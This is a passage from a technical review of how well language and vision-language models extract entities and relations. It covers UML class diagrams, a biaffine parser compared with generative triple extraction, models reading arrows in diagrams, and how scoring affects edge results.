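Liang and colleagues then tried to get the models to fix their own diagrams. To recover missing classes, they told each model what kinds of things usually become classes, such as physical objects, roles and events, and had it list the classes again before redrawing the diagram. In the six diagrams that lacked core classes, average coverage rose from 71% to 85%.

For relationships, the model was asked to explain the different types, how to draw them and when to use each one, and then to reconsider the connections in its own diagram. A score that weights errors by their severity fell by 46% on average. The reductions ranged from 79% for o1-preview on the parking lot to 27% for DeepSeek-R1 on the movie service.

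DeepSeek-R1's relationship types were sometimes still wrong after the repair. In the parking lot diagram, the experts linked the lot to its display with a composition, which means the display cannot outlive the lot. DeepSeek-R1 first drew an association, and after the repair it drew an aggregation, which is closer but still wrong. In the Stack Overflow diagram, the experts drew compositions between a question and its answers and comments. DeepSeek-R1 drew associations, and the repair did not change them.

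Similar prompts about inheritance helped somewhat. On average, the diagrams contained about 53% of the experts' inheritance groups before the repair and 69% after it. The paper reports this final share, rather than the improvement, as the repair rate.

The models did best when a program identified the exact fault. A checking tool called SDMetrics found seven faults, such as an unused class or two classes that depend on each other, and the models fixed all seven. The tool can detect these faults from the diagram alone, but deciding whether deleting a question should also delete its answer requires knowing what the software is for.

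These results come from three systems and old models, and UML experts wrote the repair prompts. Liang and colleagues also describe their method inconsistently. They write in one place that each model drew each diagram once, and in another that they chose the best of three attempts.

### Copying a relation and inferring one

Models do much better when the relationships are already in the prompt. In *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams*, Rouabhia and Hadjadj (2025) gave nine models a finished PlantUML diagram of a waste-recycling system, with 21 classes and 17 relationships but no methods. They asked the models to add methods based on 21 descriptions of how people use the system and to leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Each model did the task ten times.

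According to the paper's text, OpenAI's o3, Mistral and Claude 3.7 each preserved over 98% of the relationships. In its table, o3 and Mistral preserved 100%, but Claude 3.7 preserved 97.3%. Claude 3.7's figure exceeds 98% only when the rest of the diagram is included.

The gap between classes and relationships almost disappears for the better models. Claude 3.7 and Qwen 3 preserved slightly more of the relationships than of the classes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro preserved 100% of the classes and 97.7% of the relationships. The other four models did worse on relationships, by 8 to 31 points. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, preserved 71% of the classes and 40% of the relationships. Models can still make copying errors, as o4-mini did when it updated causal diagrams.

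DeepSeek-R1 preserved 87% of the relationships in the recycling diagram when it only had to reproduce each line of code, but it turned four compositions into associations when it drew Stack Overflow from a description. The results are not directly comparable because the systems and the scoring differ, but the tasks also clearly differ. A line of PlantUML already contains the two classes, the relationship type and the multiplicities, so a model can copy it without being able to tell a composition from an association.

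Requirements rarely supply all of that. Rahmanian and colleagues give the example "students enrol in courses", which names two classes and shows that they are connected. A model still has to decide how many courses a student may take, whether a course can exist with no students, and whether enrolment needs a class of its own, perhaps to hold a date or a grade. The sentence answers none of these questions, and two good designers might answer them differently.

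## Why do errors grow with the number of relations in a text?

Language models tend to do worse on texts that contain many relations, but the number of relations may not be the cause. The main evidence is a July 2026 paper in which Gajo and colleagues compared four language models with a much smaller graph parser. The language models did better on texts with one or two relations, and the parser did better on texts with about 18 or more. Gajo and colleagues attribute this to the formatting that a language model writes around each relation. Other results suggest different causes, such as how the output identifies each word and how many times each system was trained on the same texts.

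The count here is relations per text. Relational complexity, which is about how many items a single relation involves, is a separate matter.

### Scoring every pair of words

The parser's method comes from the study of grammar. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on. In "irrigation raises yields", the head of both nouns is "raises". The version that Gajo and colleagues use follows Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, and works in five steps:

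1. BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, reads the whole text and turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, that reflects the word and its context.
2. Smaller layers, with at most 14 million parameters, produce two new vectors for each word, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent.
3. A formula scores every possible link between two words.
4. A second formula of the same form scores the possible labels for each link.
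5. An algorithm selects the links with the highest total score that form a tree, in which every word but one has exactly one head.

The formula in the third step is the biaffine score:

s(i, j) = hᵢᵀ W dⱼ + hᵢᵀ b

Here hᵢ is the head vector of word i, dⱼ is the dependent vector of word j, and the parser learns the matrix W and the vector b in training. The first term multiplies each number in hᵢ by each number in dⱼ, weights each product by the matching entry in W, and adds up the results. It measures how well the two words fit together as head and dependent. The second term depends only on word i and measures how likely that word is to be a head. Because each word has two different vectors, "raises → yields" and "yields → raises" get different scores, so the scores also determine the direction of the relation.

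A text of 100 words has 9,900 possible links. The parser scores all of them in one pass, and no score depends on another until the last step.

### Writing the relations one at a time

For a language model, the probability of a list of triples y, given a text x, is a product over its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token the model writes depends on the text and on everything it has already written, so an early mistake can affect later relations. The model also has to avoid repeating itself and determine when to stop. It can miss a relation by never writing it down, whereas the parser scores every pair.

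The list of relations can get very long. One recipe that Gajo and colleagues used includes the step "sauté the green pepper with shallots". To link "sauté" to "shallots", the model writes about 120 characters. Only 19 of them spell out the two words and the relation, and the rest are mostly field names, quotation marks and brackets. The average recipe has 49 relations, so a full list would be roughly 6,000 characters long, ten times the length of the recipe.

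If F1 falls as the number of relations grows, each relation must have become harder to get right. The number alone does not lower F1, since a model that got 80% of the relations right in every text would score the same on large graphs as on small ones.

### Results on six datasets

Gajo and colleagues trained both kinds of system on six datasets. This table shows the parser's F1 and the best F1 of any language model:

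| Dataset | Content | Relations per text | Best language model | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 | News | 1.4 | 0.717 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.668 |
| ADE | Drug side effects | 1.6 | 0.836 (Qwen3-14B) | 0.697 |
| SciERC | Scientific papers | 2.4 | 0.444 (Qwen3-14B) | 0.351 |
| enEWT | Grammar of web text | 17.8 | 0.851 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.865 |
| SciDTB | Grammar of research abstracts | 23.4 | 0.886 (Qwen3-14B) | 0.918 |
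| ERFGC | Steps in recipes | 49.2 | 0.606 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.713 |

The parser leads by 1.4 points on enEWT, 3.2 on SciDTB and 10.7 on the recipes. Gajo and colleagues give the last gap as 13.2 points, but they compare the parser with Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.581, rather than with Llama-3.3-70B.

The trend appears only when language models are compared with the parser. The language models' own scores do not fall steadily as the graphs grow. The best model scored twice as high on SciDTB, which has 23 relations per text, as on SciERC, which has about two. SciDTB's grammatical links follow regular patterns, while SciERC requires specialist knowledge, and the parser also scored poorly on it.

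On the grammar datasets, Gajo and colleagues also helped the parser by giving it the correct word class of every word, such as noun or verb. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (Matsuda, Ma and Asahara, 2025) reports that this information raised another BERT-based parser's score on the same web text by 0.7 to 2.4 points, depending on the release of the data. That could account for the whole gap on enEWT, where the larger language models were also tested on only 100 sentences. The tree rule helps as well, since a grammatical analysis is always a tree. *DISCIE* (2025) similarly found that small scoring models could beat large models that write triples when the small models had detailed information about each entity's type.

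### The recipes

The gap on the recipes is too large to dismiss this way. F1 also fell as the number of relations in a recipe rose, with a correlation of −0.64 for Qwen3-14B and −0.21 for the parser. Squaring these figures suggests that the number of relations accounts for about 41% of the variation in Qwen3-14B's scores but only 4% of the variation in the parser's. However, there were only 29 test recipes, and the pattern is much weaker elsewhere. On SciDTB, both correlations were about −0.19.

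The parser also received far more training. Gajo and colleagues trained it for 3,000 steps with eight texts in each, or about 99 passes through the 242 training recipes. They trained Qwen3-14B, the model with the strong correlation, for one pass. They also trained second versions of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B for 3,000 steps with one text in each, or about 12 passes. With the same prompt, the extra training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.514 to 0.581 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.529 to 0.606. More passes might have narrowed the gap further, though a large model may start to memorise the recipes if it is trained on them too many times.

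### Does the formatting cause the errors?

Gajo and colleagues suggest that the formatting disrupts attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Brackets and field names add noise and push the relevant words further apart, which would get worse as the list grows. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

Their experiments test part of it by varying the amount of formatted text in the prompt. In one version, they replaced the instructions with a random code, and Qwen3-14B still learned the task and scored 0.521 on the recipes. It scored only slightly lower, 0.505, when the prompt had thousands more characters of formatting, with full instructions, descriptions of every label and another recipe with its complete list of triples. For Llama-3.3-70B, adding an example to the basic instructions raised the score from 0.494 to 0.538. If formatting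 in the prompt were a serious problem, the example should have lowered the score.

Matsuda and colleagues provide evidence about output formatting. They trained language models to write a grammatical analysis as a table with one row per word. For "irrigation raises yields", the last row would give the word's position (3), the word, its class (noun), the position of the word it depends on (2) and its relation to that word (object).

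When GPT-4o-mini wrote the table once, it got both the head and the label right for 91.4% of the words. When it added the word classes, heads and labels in three successive steps, it got 93.5% right, even though it wrote much more formatting. UDPipe 2.0, a purpose-built parser, scored 91.5% on the same text. In each of 17 languages, a language model scored best.

These percentages are not comparable with F1 on triples, but they show that a language model that writes out a graph can still do as well as a parser. One likely reason is that the table has a row for every word, so the model is less likely to skip one. Another is that the table identifies each head by number, while the triples in Gajo and colleagues' test identify words only by their spelling. One of their recipes has two steps that say "simmer", one for 10 minutes and one for 5. A triple that links "simmer" to a time doesn't show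 which step it refers to. Longer texts repeat more words, so this problem would also grow with the size of the graph.

Numbering the words might therefore help with the recipes, but neither study tried this. Matsuda and colleagues worked with single sentences, and formatting could still cause trouble in a list of 6,000 characters. Some long Arabic sentences already produced tables that exceeded the models' length limit.

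The three-step table also lets the model work out part of the answer before it writes the rest. Qwen3-32B normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but Gajo and colleagues' training removed that step, which they acknowledge probably lowered its scores.

### Other things that grow with the graph

Texts with more relations often have more types of relation to choose from. ADE has one type, CoNLL04 five, SciERC seven, the recipes 13 and the grammar datasets dozens. *HCRE* (2026) found that trained language models were more accurate when they had fewer types to choose from. Models have particular trouble with rare types. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 0.57 overall on relations in academic abstracts, but only 0.24 when every type counted equally, which gives rare types more weight.

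Relation extraction can also be less accurate on longer texts. In *MMUIE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to extract entities and relations from Wikipedia articles in 34 subject areas. Its relation F1 fell from 28.4 on articles under 1,000 tokens to 3.5 on those of 3,000 or more. The longer articles also had more types and more relations that span several sentences, so the drop cannot be attributed to length alone.

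If crowding causes errors, breaking a text into statements with one fact each should help. *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) found that this recovered more relations, but mainly for small models such as Qwen3-0.6B. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling*, simplified sentences and also replaced pronouns with the names they stood for. Together, the two steps raised recall on rare relations by over 20%. Replacing pronouns may account for much of the gain, since a model can't name the right entity without identifying what "it" refers to.

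### Larger models on whole documents

Gajo and colleagues tested no frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available. Other studies have, though usually without training them for the task.

*DOREMI* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports a given-nodes test on DocRED, the collection of Wikipedia passages. GPT-4.1 received each passage with a list of its entities and 96 relation types, and had to consider every pair. The reference contains 12,275 relations, but GPT-4.1 wrote only 3,422, and about one in five of those was right. Its F1 was 0.08, compared with 0.62 for the best trained model that scores pairs. GPT-4.1 scored even lower on Re-DocRED, a corrected version, so the many true relations known to be missing from DocRED's reference do not explain the result. Llama-3.3-70B wrote even fewer relations, perhaps because Menotti and colleagues limited its answers to 1,000 tokens.

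Two studies scored entities and relations separately on the same documents. Zhang and colleagues had models find both in Re-DocRED. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tables*, had models turn documents into databases, and supplied the correct entities for the relation test. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Model | Documents | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Re-DocRED | 64.5 | 12.0 |
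| DeepSeek R1 | Re-DocRED | 67.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen, trained for the task | Re-DocRED | 88.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o | Database documents | 70.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Database documents | 78.1 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database documents | 84.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Database documents | 80.1 | 72.3 |

The newer models did much better, but the gap remains even when they have the correct entities. The database documents are long, averaging about 43,000 tokens. They are somewhat artificial because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from existing databases to ensure that the text supported every entry. The scoring is fairly lenient because it counts matching cells in a table, so a relation with one wrong end can still earn partial credit.

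The extraction procedure affected relation scores much more than entity scores. When GPT-5.4 worked through DocETL, a tool that divides extraction into stages, instead of responding to a single prompt, its relation score fell from 72.3 to 41.5, while its entity score fell from 80.1 to 74.9.

Neither study broke these scores down by the number of relations in a document. But size had little effect on the scores for causal diagrams, so the decline on recipes may not apply to newer models.

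### One relation at a time

Removing the list does not remove the errors. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) marked two entities in a text and asked only for the relation between them. On average across seven datasets, GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, while a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.83 after training on the same kinds of text. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that picks a label instead of writing one, also beat both frontier models after training. Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that the higher scores came from the training rather than from how the model gives its answer.

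In training, a model learns, among other things, how each dataset distinguishes similar labels, and a few examples can teach some of this. In *AfriSUD* (2026), which tests grammatical analysis in nine African languages, GPT-5.2 got both the head and label right for 16.5% of words with no examples and 52.5% with five. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with five examples, finding the right head for 73.0% of words and both the right head and label for 59.2%, still well below the scores of models trained on the task.

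## Do models read the arrows in a diagram or guess them?

Arrows in a diagram show relations directly, but a model still has to see which boxes each arrow joins and which way it points. Models from 2024 often got this wrong, and some of their correct answers were guesses based on which things are usually related. Models from 2026 read arrows much better, though they still make many mistakes in crowded diagrams. Poor vision probably explains more of those mistakes than poor reasoning does.

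### How a model receives an image

A vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector that represents the patch and its surroundings. A projection layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and writes an answer.

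Boxes are easier for this system to read than arrows. A box is compact and usually has a printed name. An arrow may be only a few pixels wide, run through many patches and cross other lines, and its direction depends on a small arrowhead.

Training also affects how well models read arrows. Many models use CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, or a similar encoder. *Unlocking UML Class Diagram Understanding in Vision Language Models* notes that these encoders learned from real-world images, which makes them good at identifying objects. Photo captions usually name the main objects, but few captions mention which way an arrow points.

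A model can therefore get an arrow wrong because the encoder does not pass on where the line goes, or because the language model receives that information and does not use it. A model may also get an arrow right without reading it. If a food web includes grass and a rabbit, for example, the model could guess the arrow between them from the labels alone.

### Food webs and computer networks

TopoBench-180, the test set in *TopoAgent*, contains 180 diagrams from school science material, Wikipedia, image searches and similar sources. Of these, 54 are "web-style" diagrams, such as food webs, which mostly use arrows. The other 126 show how devices such as routers and servers connect, usually with plain lines. The web-style diagrams average 10 nodes and 14 edges, and the network diagrams average 12 nodes and 23 edges. The network diagrams have more edges partly because each plain line counts as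 two, one in each direction.

GPT-4o screened the diagrams for readable labels and clear connections and drafted the reference graphs, which human annotators then corrected. If this affected GPT-4o's own scores, it probably raised them. The scores mentioned earlier, 93.3 on nodes and 32.8 on edges, are for the web-style diagrams. Only 38% of the arrows GPT-4o listed for those diagrams were right, and it found 30% of the true ones. On the network diagrams, it scored 85.2 on nodes and 53.5 on edges.

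Giving GPT-4o the name of every node raised its edge score to only 49.5 on web-style diagrams and 64.0 on network diagrams, so most of its errors on web-style diagrams remained.

The rise on those diagrams is still larger than missing names can easily explain. By the same rough calculation as for GPT-5.6, GPT-4o had already found the nodes at both ends of about 87% of the arrows, and making up for the other 13% would raise its score only to about 38. The rest of the rise may come from the model having one task fewer, since *TopoAgent* suggests that finding nodes and edges in a single pass is hard in itself.

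The paper also categorizes the errors of its own system, which runs GPT-4o in several stages. On web-style diagrams, 33% of the errors were invented arrows, 33% were missing arrows and 26% were reversed arrows, an error that is far rarer when models work from text. On network diagrams, where most lines have no direction, 56% of the errors were missing edges and 25% were mismatched names.

Business process diagrams show a similar gap. In a 2025 study by Deka and Devereux, which the class-diagram paper describes, GPT-4.1 scored 80.7 on the names of elements and 47.5 on the relations between them.

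### Newer models on the same diagrams

Newer models do much better on the web-style diagrams. Guo and colleagues gave 162 of the 180 diagrams to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, leaving out 18 network diagrams that were private or had faulty reference graphs. These are the edge scores:

| Model | Web-style diagrams | Network diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o, given the nodes | 49.5 | 64.0 |
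| GPT-5.6 | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2 | 51.8 |

The GPT-4o scores come from the full set, but it scored almost the same on the smaller one. On web-style diagrams, both new models beat GPT-4o by more than 30 points, even when GPT-4o had the correct nodes and they did not. The new models improved less on network diagrams, where Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below GPT-4o.

The double counting of plain lines may explain part of that low score. A model that traced every line in a network diagram perfectly but listed each one only once would have a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of only 0.67. Claude Opus 5 also scored 51.1 on Guo and colleagues' computer-generated network diagrams, where most lines have no arrowheads, but 96.5 on their diagrams of natural processes. GPT-5.6 scored 91.0 and 89.6 on the same two kinds. Listing each line once would not lower a perfect reading's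 score to 51, so Claude Opus 5 must have made other errors too.

Guo and colleagues base their finding that direction is no longer a major bottleneck on computer-generated route maps. GPT-5.6 scored 86.7 on these maps whether the routes ran one way or both ways. The diagram's difficulty mattered more. Across all six kinds of computer-generated diagram, GPT-5.6 scored 94.4 on simple ones, 84.9 on medium ones and 76.8 on difficult ones, which generally have more nodes, edges and crossing lines. It also did slightly worse when several lines joined the same two nodes.

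### Testing for guesses

The idea that models guess relations comes largely from *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models. Most of the questions were multiple choice with four options, so a model choosing at random would get 25% of those right.

They began with computer-generated diagrams that had between two and nine entities and arrows placed at random. An arrow might connect a cow to something that has nothing to do with cows, so the only way to know about it was to read it. They then repeated the questions on diagrams whose arrows joined related things, and on 1,001 real diagrams from subjects such as ecology, astronomy and geology. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

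| Diagrams | Question | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrows | Which entity is in the diagram? | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| Random arrows | Which pair is connected? | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Arrows between related things | Which pair is connected? | 70.9 | 82.8 |
| Real diagrams | Relation, no knowledge needed | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| Real diagrams | Relation, knowledge needed | 68.7 | 84.1 |

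One small model, LLaVA, lowered the average for entities by scoring only 38.9%. GPT-4o, GPT-4V and the largest Qwen model all scored above 97%. The models did much worse on arrows, even when the arrows' appearance, the prompt or the number of worked examples changed.

However, models did better than guessing on the questions about random arrows. GPT-4o's 76.6% is the score expected from working out the answer to about 69% of the questions and picking at random on the rest. By the same calculation, the figure for the average model is about 45%.

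#### Adding meaning to the arrows

Hou and colleagues made the related diagrams by drawing arrows only between entities whose names had similar enough vectors in Word2Vec, an older method that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. They otherwise made the diagrams the same way as before. The average score for identifying a connected pair rose by 12 points, and GPT-4o's rose by 6.

This is good evidence for guessing, because a model that relied only on the arrows would have gained nothing from the names. The models could have picked the pair that sounded most closely related. Knowing that two things are related doesn't help a model count an entity's arrows, and scores on counting questions barely changed, from 52.6% to 53.3%.

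#### Asking questions that need no knowledge

Real diagrams are more complicated than the random ones, but the three large commercial models did better on them, averaging 81% on questions such as which animal preys on another. Most of this advantage disappeared when Hou and colleagues asked which entity was connected to another, without mentioning predators or anything else about the subject. The nine models averaged 60.0% on these questions, almost the same as on random arrows, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than it had on random arrows.

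Entity questions were only a little harder when they needed knowledge. GPT-4o scored 93.6% on those that didn't and 93.1% on those that did.

These results show that knowledge helped the models, but they don't show that the models ignored the arrows. A person who knows what fish eat would also find a food web easier to read. The questions also differ in wording, so some may have been harder than others.

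#### Larger diagrams

Hou and colleagues also divided the real diagrams into five groups by the number of entities. As the diagrams grew, accuracy on entities stayed about the same, while accuracy on relations fell noticeably. They take this as a sign that models answer relation questions well only when the diagram is simple.

The fall is also evidence against the strongest version of the guessing hypothesis, that models answer entirely from memory. If they did, extra boxes and arrows should have made little difference, because every question had four options whatever the size of the diagram. The fall suggests that models were reading arrows in small diagrams and had trouble doing so in larger ones.

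#### Arrows that contradict what the model knows

In one test, Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4o two questions about a food web, one about predators and one about the number of food chains. GPT-4o answered both. It gave the same answers when they erased all the arrows, and again when they replaced the arrows with random ones, even though the random arrows changed the correct answers.

The predator question is somewhat unfair, because a fish still eats krill even if someone erases the arrow between them. The food chain question is a fairer test, because a diagram without arrows has no food chains to count. The test used only one diagram and one model, so it shows that GPT-4o could ignore arrows altogether but doesn't measure how often it did.

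Other work found similar shortcuts. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o describing a diagram correctly when the arrows run from top to bottom, as in most charts, or when the labels suggest the relations. It failed on a diagram with neither clue. The paper also cites *FlowVQA* (2024), in which turning flowcharts upside down considerably lowered models' scores, even though every connection stayed the same.

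#### Do newer models still guess?

Some indirect evidence suggests that models guess. GPT-5.6 scored 80.3 on the edges of TopoBench's web-style diagrams but only 61.9 on Guo and colleagues' computer-generated food webs, its lowest score on any of their six kinds of diagram. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.2 and 54.7. The generated food webs mostly contain plausible arrows from prey to predator, but each includes only some of the plausible arrows. The fact that foxes eat rabbits and mice doesn't show which of those arrows is in the diagram, and a model that relies on it may list both.

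Other explanations are possible. The real diagrams have been public for years, so they may have been in the training data. The generated food webs include misleading crossings and arrows that run close to the wrong animal. A better check would repeat the test with erased and contradictory arrows on current models, using many diagrams.

### Teaching an encoder to see arrows

Terashita and colleagues suspected that encoders learn to rely on labels and positions because these clues are usually enough. To remove these clues, they generated 100,000 diagrams with random arrows and layouts, each with up to eight nodes labelled only with letters. Each diagram had a caption that listed its arrows, such as `A --> B`. They trained CLIP to give matching diagrams and captions similar vectors, and mismatched ones different vectors.

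To see what the encoder had learned, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the encoder's output. Guessing would give 50%. They also attached GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it to write the list of arrows while they kept the encoder fixed. These are the results for the larger of the two versions of CLIP that they tested:

| Test | Original CLIP | After training on diagrams |
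|---|---|---|
| Probe: is this node present? | 99.9% | 100% |
| Probe: does a line join these two nodes? | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Probe: which way does the arrow point? | 50.9% | 86.0% |
| List of arrows written by GPT-2 (F1) | 0.668 | 0.966 |

From the original encoder's output, the probe could identify the letters in the picture almost perfectly but could not tell which way an arrow pointed. GPT-2 had the same training in both cases, so the improvement in its lists must come from the encoder. Terashita and colleagues conclude that the encoder was the bottleneck.

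In another test, Terashita and colleagues gave the original encoder one diagram and had it find others with the same arrows in a different layout. It mostly returned diagrams with similar labels and positions instead, which shows that it relied more on those features than on the arrows. After training, it found the right diagrams almost every time.

A simple probe can miss information that an encoder contains. After training, the probe was right about whether two nodes were joined only 73.5% of the time, yet GPT-2 could list nearly every arrow using the same encoder. The original CLIP may therefore also have contained more information about direction than the 50.9% suggests.

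GPT-4o scored 0.500 on the same lists. That comparison is less informative, because GPT-2 was trained on tens of thousands of these diagrams and GPT-4o on none. The study also doesn't show that GPT-4o's encoder has the same weakness as CLIP.

### The language model's share

The class-diagram paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 16,000 questions about class diagrams made from real Java programs. A typical question asks which class lies between two others in a chain of relationships. Training raised the model's accuracy from 44.4% to 88.3%. Training only the language part raised it to 85.9%, while training only the vision part made little difference.

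Since the encoder had not changed, most of the gain must have come from better use of its output. The two studies can both be right, because they used different encoders and different tasks. A language model can reliably read an arrow's direction only if the encoder captures it and the model can use the encoder's output.

But the class-diagram result only partly measures how well models read arrows. Seven of the 17 kinds of question ask for attributes or methods printed inside a box, so a model can answer them without following any lines. The language part also had to learn which symbols stand for composition and aggregation. Some test images may also have appeared in training with other questions, because the paper states only that the test set also includes unseen images.

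Even after training, the model often named a class or attribute when the right answer was "none", as for a class with no parent. It did this 66 times, compared with 119 times before training. This resembles GPT-4o's answers about the food web with no arrows, and it can happen even when the encoder works well.

### Drawing a diagram from text

When a model draws a diagram from text, its errors can't come from misreading an image. In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) had three models draw diagrams for 361 computer vision papers. The models received each paper's text, the original caption and a description of the published diagram's layout, and wrote their drawings as SVG, a text format for graphics.

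A program matched the nodes in each drawing with those in the published diagram. It then scored paths instead of single arrows, so a drawing could get credit for an arrow straight from A to C when the original goes through B. Only nodes that appear in both diagrams counted towards the path score.

| Model | Node precision | Node recall | Node F1 | Path F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
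| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Models still score lower on relations than on nodes, but the main difference from reading a diagram is that they do badly on the nodes too. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew an average of 32 nodes per diagram, missed half of the nodes in the originals. Llama 4 Maverick drew only 11 and missed more than two-thirds. As with causal diagrams from academic papers, the model has to choose what to include, and its choices may differ from those in the original diagram.

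The path scores are also probably too low. Under Liang and You's formula, the program removes unmatched nodes before it looks for paths. If a drawing skips B, the program deletes B from the original, which breaks the original's path from A to C. It then counts the drawing's arrow from A to C as an error, although the path score was meant to allow such shortcuts.

The scoring also depends on vision, because another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, had to find the arrows in both the original diagrams and the drawings. Two researchers checked one detected arrow per diagram and found that about 86% of those from the originals and 90% of those from the drawings were real. They did not measure how many arrows the model missed, and it found none in 61 of the drawings.

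Human ratings suggest that the drawings were poor anyway. Two researchers compared 50 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's drawings with the originals and rated how well each one preserved the original's logic, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.33, and nearly half scored 0. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may draw much better.

### Poor vision or poor reasoning?

Recent evidence suggests that the errors come mostly from vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's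 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. If the models had seen the pictures correctly but reasoned badly about them, extra reasoning should have helped more.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The test therefore over-represents what those models found hard, and the 73% is not a general measure of how often models misread pictures. It also covers many visual skills, such as counting objects and naming colours, rather than arrows in particular.

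*TopoAgent* tests vision on diagrams more directly. When GPT-4o also received cropped parts of each picture and the text that a separate program had read from it, its edge score rose from 32.8 to 40.5 on web-style diagrams. Its node score was already high and rose by only two points, so most of the improvement was in the arrows. But on network diagrams, the edge score rose only from 53.5 to 54.1.

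Perhaps the best evidence comes from comparing diagrams with text. Several models from 2025 and 2026 made no errors on Schoenberg and colleagues' texts about made-up nouns, so they can track up to 22 relations when the text states each one plainly. GPT-5.6 is newer than most of those models, yet it scored 84.9 on Guo and colleagues' medium diagrams, most of which have no more than 22 edges. The diagrams show relations just as explicitly, but the model has to follow lines to find them. The two tests also differ in other ways, since the texts describe neat loops and the diagrams have more varied shapes, but the comparison suggests that following the lines is harder than keeping track of the relations.

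## How much of the gap comes from the way graphs are scored?

Some of the gap would exist even if models were equally good at finding entities and relations. A model that misses one entity also loses every relation attached to it, and most possible relations in a graph are wrong. Human-made reference graphs also often leave out relations that the text supports. These effects considerably lower scores on academic papers and Wikipedia passages. They explain less of the gap on computer-generated diagrams, where the reference graph is complete by design and GPT-5.6 still did much worse on edges than on nodes.

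### Missing nodes

If a model finds each node with probability r, and its misses are independent, it finds both ends of an edge with probability r², so its edge recall can't be much higher than r². For example, a model that finds 60% of the nodes finds both ends of only 36% of the edges.

On the academic papers, Claude Opus 4.5 had a node recall of 0.57 in Saklad and colleagues' main scoring. Squaring that gives an estimated limit of 0.33 on edge recall, which was 0.31. Allowing for variation between papers raises the limit to about 0.37, because the papers where the model found most of the variables increase the average of the squares. Either way, missing variables could account for most of the missing arrows.

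The same calculation gives a very different result for GPT-4o. Its edge recall was 0.30 on web-style diagrams, where the limit is about 0.87, and 0.47 on network diagrams, where the limit is about 0.73.

These estimates are rough, and neither paper makes them. The scores for the academic papers give partial credit and more weight to central variables, and the estimates for GPT-4o use node F1 instead of node recall.

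A given-nodes test measures the effect more directly. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to find the edges between a list of nodes, then changed only the list. The table compares their result with the given-nodes tests from earlier sections. Scores are edge F1 out of 100. The last column shows how much of the shortfall from 100 disappeared when the system had the correct nodes.

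| System | Material | Nodes found by a model | Correct nodes | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Academic papers | 29.7 | 55.1 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Web-style diagrams | 32.8 | 49.5 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Network diagrams | 53.5 | 64.0 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | Both kinds of diagram | 67.3 | 78.2 | 33% |

Giving the model the correct nodes removed between a quarter and a third of the shortfall in most cases, so most of it has other causes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the effect is much smaller than the upper limit from the first calculation. Many of the missing arrows probably involved both a variable the model had missed and a connection it would have missed anyway.

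Guo and colleagues' experiment also suggests that squaring the node score is a reasonable rule for diagrams. They tried three imperfect lists of nodes, with F1 scores of 85.8, 92.0 and 92.2. Multiplying the edge score with correct nodes, 78.2, by the square of each node score gives predicted edge scores of 57.6, 66.2 and 66.5. The actual scores were 60.9, 67.1 and 67.3.

### More wrong arrows than right ones

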